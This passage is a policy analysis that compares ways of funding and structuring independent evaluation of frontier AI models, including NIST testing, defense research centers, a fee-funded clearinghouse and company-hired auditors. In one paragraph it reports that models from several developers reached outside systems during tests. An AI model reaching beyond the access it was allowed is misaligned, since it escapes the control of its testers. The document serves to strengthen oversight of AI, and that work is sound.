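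Cooperative agreements had four main alternatives. Federal staff could test models themselves, defense research centers could do it for them, a federal clearinghouse could assign auditors and pay them from industry fees, or companies could hire their own auditors. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research group, argues that no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, so predictions about how well any of these designs would work are partly guesses.

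### Testing by federal staff

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have never seen. Outsiders contribute a private dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST tests them in the order they arrive. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard listing each model by name, with its scores and a measure of their uncertainty. NIST doesn't offer to pay data contributors, but they get free measurements of other people's models on a problem they care about.

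The program is very small so far. It began with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually. The three tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, so none is aimed at dangerous abilities. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a good score is not an endorsement.

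The main limit is how NIST understands neutrality, and more tests wouldn't remove it. In answers about an earlier evaluation program, NIST said that as a neutral party it does not select systems, test products or examine any technology that its owner hasn't submitted. That works well for comparing methods, because researchers who want to know which approach is best will send in their models. But a developer that suspects its model is dangerous can choose not to submit it.

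CAISSI comes closer to judging products through its voluntary agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer.

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, gives the national security agencies a separate, classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattack and cyberdefense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the government asks developers for up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before those models go to other "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. Developers can refuse. The order doesn't require an unclassified report to Congress or give GAO a role, and the public can't use freedom of information requests to get the criteria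 or results, as the news and opinion site Tech Policy Press complained.

### Assessment by defense research centers

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the order's threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. IAPS, an AI policy research group, notes that the NSA has to consult others, including the White House science adviser and the national cyber director. But they all work for the president, so consulting them does little to answer the objection.

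The federation wants the Defense Department to designate some FFRDCs, contracted research centers like the one MITRE runs for NIST, as independent assessors. Its candidates include centers at MITRE, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The assessors would check the evaluation, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would have the smaller job of publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

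These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation concludes that they have no stake in how the government classifies a model, but the Defense Department pays them and may badly want to use the model they are assessing. MITRE is also building AI agents for NIST. If those agents ran on a model that MITRE had to assess, a bad result would hurt its own project.

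The federation compares its plan to FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use, in which assessors do the testing and agencies decide. However, cloud companies usually hire and pay their FedRAMP assessors, so the comparison supports the division of labor but offers little evidence about independence. The federation also concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. The government has at most 30 days, so even a short delay matters.

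An FFRDC could develop shared methods too. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposed a new one for the Commerce Department that would work on measurement and benchmarks. It could probably hire faster than NIST and keep a team together longer than a two-year award would. But the government would be its main customer, and a university with a cooperative agreement has more freedom to choose its questions and publish the answers.

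### A clearinghouse that collects fees and assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rely on tests by developers or by vendors they choose. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The industry would pay for the audits, but a developer couldn't reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

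Others have proposed parts of the same design. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, because the philanthropy that has supported outside testing so far is unpredictable and too small. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favors a market in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organizations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would opt in to earn a trusted signal of compliance and more certainty about their legal position. Competition could make verification cheaper and better, but companies could choose the most lenient verifier. The clearinghouse addresses this problem by assigning evaluators neutrally.

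The clearinghouse's weak point is its opt-in fee. A company can decline to join if it expects a bad result, or leave after receiving one. There are only a few frontier developers, so the clearinghouse might lose a large part of its income if one or two left. Making the fee compulsory would solve this, but Congress would have to pass a law, and the clearinghouse would start to look like a regulator.

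The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and the federation itself believes that the Supreme Court has made agencies less independent and that partisan influence on them is growing. Its remedy is to have private auditors do the technical work while the government oversees them. This gives politicians less direct influence over test results, but a president could still appoint a clearinghouse head who accredits only friendly auditors.

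### Auditors that companies hire

The companies' own plan is the furthest along. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The signers wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now.

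The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, and negotiates what the auditor can see. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish them.

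The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but Desai's examples are convincing. An auditor might review safety controls it helped design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers might still read its report as a general endorsement.

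Under the accord, auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" rather than whether the model is safe. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had planned without checking whether those tests would catch a dangerous ability. Checking that requires good measurement methods, and the accord doesn't pay anyone to develop them.

### What other industries suggest about independence

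The usual evidence against company-paid auditors is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses. Tech Policy Press draws the lesson that "financial dependence undermines oversight". Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company. In response, Congress limited the consulting that auditors can do for the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms in 2002, but it still let companies choose and pay their auditors. The clearinghouse would therefore be stricter than the financial system the federation cites as a precedent.

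An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence than a single scandal of how much the method of payment matters. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* in 2013. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

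This evidence supports the clearinghouse fairly strongly, with two reservations. The researchers changed several things at once, so neutral assignment may explain only part of the result. Pollution audits are also much easier to recheck than AI evaluations, because a second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. Two teams of AI evaluators may disagree about how to measure a model's ability to attack a network, and then nobody can tell whether the first team was lenient. A clearinghouse would need shared methods, like those NIST funds through its awards, before it could discipline a bad auditor.

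The federation also compares AI with cars, for which it says credible crash tests depend on independent evaluation. American carmakers, however, certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks some of them by buying cars from dealers and testing them. Evaluators can't buy an unreleased AI model this way, so even those with independent funding face a bigger obstacle in getting access than crash testers do.

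Recent incidents show what outside evaluators can miss without access to companies' records. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. Freedman has a stake in this argument as the head of Fathom, which supports more outside verification, but the claim is probably right because the evidence was mostly in the companies' own records.

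Several proposals address funding and access together. In comments to NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that studied AI accountability, Mozilla argued that audits are more reliable only when auditors have the right incentives, enough independence and enough access. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends tying funding to access. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Evaluators inside a company might notice an incident that it would never have sent out for testing, but working alongside a team every day can also make them reluctant to embarrass it.

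### Dependence on public money

Defenders of industry funding can reply that government money also makes evaluators dependent on their funder. The Commerce Department has canceled large research awards, and CAISI officials have reportedly begun answering to the White House. An administration that wants American AI to lead the world has its own reasons to prefer evaluations that report few problems. Public funding doesn't guarantee public control, since carmakers provided only about a fifth of the money for the alcohol sensor and still had a large say in the work.

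The reply is right, but depending on the government doesn't have the same effects as depending on a developer. A developer wants a good result for its own model every time. Officials care about many companies and many risks, and sometimes they want to hear bad news, such as a weakness in software that the military uses. They are most likely to interfere when a finding embarrasses the president or threatens a favored industry. An evaluator with money from both NIST and a foundation could survive losing either source. Combining funders seems more practical than looking for one with no interests.

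### A dangerous finding ten days before release

Suppose a nonprofit finds that a new model can take over the software that controls hospital drug pumps. The developer plans to release the model in ten days. The nonprofit wants the developer to fix the problem and let it test the repaired version, and then it wants to tell the public.

None of the five designs lets anyone compel access to the repaired model or block its release. That would take a law. Bills in Congress would move in this direction, including one that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Tech Policy Press describes as requiring independent audits and security testing. The designs do differ in who can delay publication of the finding and who can cut off the nonprofit's money:

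| Design | Who can delay publication | Who can withdraw funding |
|---|---|---|
| Federal staff test the model | The agency and the officials above it | Congress or the administration can cut the agency's budget; the nonprofit has no award to lose |
| A defense research center | The agencies that control the classified results | The Defense Department |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under whatever rules it adopts | The clearinghouse, or developers that stop paying fees |
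| Auditor hired by the company | The developer, through its contract | The developer |
| Cooperative agreement with NIST | The developer, if its access terms allow; NIST can ask for a delay | NIST, when the next year's money is due |

Some delay is reasonable in every case, because hospitals need time to protect their pumps before attackers read about the weakness, but a delay with no end date is dangerous.

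If NIST tested the model through AITE, the nonprofit would be an outside contributor of a secret set of hacking tasks. The nonprofit would learn something only if the developer had submitted the model and NIST reached it in the queue within ten days. NIST would then have to decide whether to put the score on its leaderboard, and its road map has no special rule for results that could help attackers.

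The nonprofit could also be MITRE, working as a defense research center. Its report would reach agencies that understand the threat and can warn hospitals quietly. But the order's benchmarks are classified, so MITRE probably couldn't tell the public what it found, even if the developer released the model unchanged and the agencies did nothing.

Under the clearinghouse, the developer couldn't fire the nonprofit or pick a friendlier replacement, but it could still threaten to leave the scheme. The clearinghouse could protect itself by collecting each fee before the audit begins and promising in advance to publish serious findings after, say, 60 days. Companies might be less willing to join on those terms, but the scheme would be of little use if they could quit after a bad audit.

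A nonprofit auditor hired by the company would have the quickest access to the people who can stop the release. If the board committee took the finding seriously, it could delay the model that same week, which no official in the other designs can order. If the company disputed the finding or tried to narrow the audit, the nonprofit would have to resist pressure from its own client, and a confidentiality clause might stop it from warning anyone else.

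NIST's standard terms for cooperative agreements don't include a veto over publication. The nonprofit would still have needed the developer's permission to use an unreleased model, and the developer might have asked for the right to review or delay any paper in exchange. NIST could help by having the nonprofit settle those terms, including a fixed limit on any delay, before testing starts.

The award would also pay for developing a test, and the finding about the drug pumps would be a by-product. If NIST then wanted the nonprofit to test the repaired model by Friday and report back privately, it would need a separate contract. Ten days is very little time to arrange one, so NIST would have to sign it before anyone knew which model would fail.
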